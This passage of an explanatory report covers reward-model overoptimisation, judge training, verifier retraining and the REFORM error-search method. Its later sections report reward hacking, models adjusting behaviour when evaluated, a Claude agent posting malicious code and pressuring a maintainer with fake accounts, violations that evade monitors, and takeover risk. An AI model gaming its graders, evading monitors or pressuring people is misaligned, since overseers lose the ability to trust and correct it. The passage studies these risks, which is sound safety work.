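Quality also held up longer with answer-only judges. Over about 460 steps, ratings fell an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 with thinking judges. With the 4-billion-weight thinking judge, the two smallest generators were still close to their best at the end, but the 4-billion-weight generator peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-weight one around step 130. In a separate comparison, a 4-billion-weight generator's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating, which uses a different scale, fell from 803 to 501.

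A more accurate judge could be a worse trainer because the fixed test used stories by people, whereas training used stories by a changing generator. A judge can lose accuracy on one set of stories without losing it on the other. It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong, as with the systematic errors described earlier. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that the thinking judges may have learned reasoning that reached the right verdict on human stories but was unreliable on anything else, since GRPO rewarded only the verdict. They did not measure any of these effects directly.

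A less interesting possibility is that the gold judge, which was also an answer-only model, had similar preferences to the answer-only judges. The researchers also used a different model, with 235 billion weights, to compare 80 pairs of stories from the best stage of each run. It chose the story from answer-only training 42 times, close to an even split. The finding that answer-only judges train better generators therefore needs confirmation from people or unrelated models.

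Another result avoids part of this problem because it compares thinking judges only with each other. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a generator. The version from step 250, which had 79.2% accuracy on the fixed test, trained a better generator than the version from step 300, which had 82.3%. A developer who kept the most accurate version would therefore have chosen the worse trainer, although the gap in accuracy is small and this was a single experiment.

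A high gold rating did not guarantee good writing either. In one of the answer-only runs, 94% of the generator's stories at its peak began with the same line. A judge that is shown only two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, though anyone reading a collection of them would notice it.

### Larger judges and fresher labels

Larger judges did better in both sets of experiments. In the story experiments, the best gold rating of a 4-billion-weight generator rose from 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size to 1,719 with one of 14 billion weights. With that 231-point gap, the gold judge would prefer the second generator's stories about 79% of the time. The gains continued once the judge was larger than the generator. They were less regular with thinking judges, where the 8-billion-weight judge led to a slightly higher rating than the 14-billion-weight one (1,507 to 1,451).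 Reddy M and Karmakar likewise found that a stronger language model was a more robust judge of code under best-of-N.

Size is not the only way to improve a judge, since Meta's 32-billion-weight judge, trained on its generator's own attempts, beat an untrained one almost four times as large. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much regular retraining could help. Suppose a generator covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model before each one. Every round then covers only $d/k$, so the total gain is

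$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the distance covered, but only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The formula breaks down at very short distances, so the calculation can't hold for very large $k$. Retraining doesn't reduce the part of the loss caused by ordinary noise, which is already included in $\alpha$.

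Reddy M and Karmakar tested reward model retraining with GRPO on a task where running the output reveals its true quality. With a frozen reward model, the learned score rose while true quality fell by 90%. When they refitted the reward model on true results for a tenth of the outputs, final quality was six times as high as with the frozen one. Quality was lower when the same number of new labels came from a language model, so the benefit of retraining depended on the source of the labels and not only on how recent they were.

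The choice of outputs to label also matters. In one set of experiments on short programs, labelling the programs that the current verifier ranked highest was about ten times as efficient as labelling programs at random. The most harmful errors are among the highest-scored outputs, which random sampling rarely picks.

### Searching for the errors first

Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before a generator exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for good responses that it scores too low. The search starts with a generator trained to write good responses. At each token, REFORM considers only continuations to which this generator gives a high probability, and picks one that the reward model scores low, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The resulting response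 should still be good despite its low score.

The search for bad responses that the reward model overrates uses a generator trained on the same preference data with the labels swapped, so that it writes bad responses, and steers it towards high scores. A new bad response counts as a failure if the reward model scores it above the original good one, and a new good response counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad one.

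Pathmanathan and Huang applied this search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had fitted best, then added the corrected failures to the training data and trained a new reward model. They used two datasets about harmful and harmless responses. The additions made each training set about 10% larger, while a rival method that recombines existing responses made it eight times as large.

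On average, the new reward models were less affected when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

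The gains carried over to generators but were modest. With best-of-16, PPO and DPO, responses were about as harmless as before or slightly more so, according to Google's Gemini. They were just as readable, but slightly less varied by some measures.

REFORM assumes that a generator trained to write bad responses still writes bad ones when the search pushes it towards high scores. If it occasionally writes a good response, the method trains the reward model to score that response lower. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to check samples for this problem, and suggest that developers could have people label the responses instead. They also acknowledge that no search of this kind can find every failure. A generator trained for thousands of steps against the repaired reward model may find errors that the search missed, so developers would probably need to repeat the process during training.

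### Learning to look right

People who work on AI safety worry that a generator rewarded for passing a verifier's judgement may learn to produce answers that only look right. Researchers have found that language-model judges sometimes accept answers with no content.

One of Paul Christiano's central arguments at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 was that training gives AI systems an incentive to get high scores rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that systems under test already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a judge's accuracy during testing may overstate how well it can predict what a system will do later.

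*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of Christiano's first lecture, which put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them.

As an example of gaming, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The case shows that a current model can try to deceive a human reviewer to complete a task. It doesn't show how much training against imperfect judges contributed to that behaviour. Finding out would require comparing models trained in different ways.

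Reddy M and Karmakar tested whether deliberate deception and selection could each inflate a judge's scores. They had language models judge programs written for two standard coding benchmarks and used the benchmarks' tests as the gold score. When they prompted a model to write programs that would inflate the judge's scores, it failed. But when they searched through ordinary programs, written with no intention to deceive, they found ones that the judge scored an average of 0.53 above their test results, where 1 is a perfect score. Selection alone was enough to make outputs look far better than they were, as it was with the short programs.

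The experiment gives no evidence that models are already good at persuading judges on purpose. However, the model was only prompted, and training can teach more than a prompt can. Kirchner and colleagues' "sneaky" provers, for example, learned through training to write wrong solutions that convinced a verifier.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is doing something that developers didn't intend but that earns high reward, from reward seeking, which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model might consider writing a program that passes only the known tests, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. A judge that sees only the output would find no fault, because the output is what the developers wanted, but the model might cheat as soon as it expected to get away with it.

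*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentive behind such behaviour. Suppose that breaking a safety rule earns 1 extra point of reward, and a monitor catches 5% of violations and subtracts 10 points for each one caught. A violation still gains half a point on average. If the monitor catches 20%, a violation loses a point on average, and training discourages it. But the generator can learn to commit violations that the monitor rarely catches, and these again gain points on average. Baum concludes that better monitors help but leave the incentive in place, so more training can make a system less safe.

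Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect cheating. When a monitor detects cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that output to a separate set of weights, rather than penalising the output. Developers delete these weights after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

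### Can verifiers keep up?

Developers can use each new generation of models to build better verifiers, and can retrain those verifiers as the generator changes. The experiments with larger judges and fresh labels support this, as does Kirchner and colleagues' finding that verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds. Christiano partly agrees. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

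Retraining a verifier on outputs that fool it requires correct labels for those outputs. For programs, running the code supplies them. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, labels from another language model were a poorer substitute, and for a research plan or a letter of condolence there may be nothing better than the opinion of a model or a person. Geoffrey Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. If the people labelling the outputs are also fooled, the verifier learns to repeat their mistakes.

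It also assumes that verifiers improve at least as fast as generators learn to exploit them, and the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights and found that both peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting point, so the larger one did not overoptimise more. In the story experiments, the largest generator peaked much earlier than the others with a thinking judge, but was still improving at step 450 with an answer-only judge of the same size. One study measured distance and the other counted training steps, so the results don't directly conflict. They suggest that how well a judge copes with a stronger generator depends on how developers trained the judge, not just on its size.

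Finally, repairing a verifier after it fails works only if developers notice the failure and can reverse its consequences. If a generator learns to open every story with the same line, developers can retrain the verifier and start again. Baum is concerned with systems capable of causing major harm, where even one undetected failure might be unacceptable.
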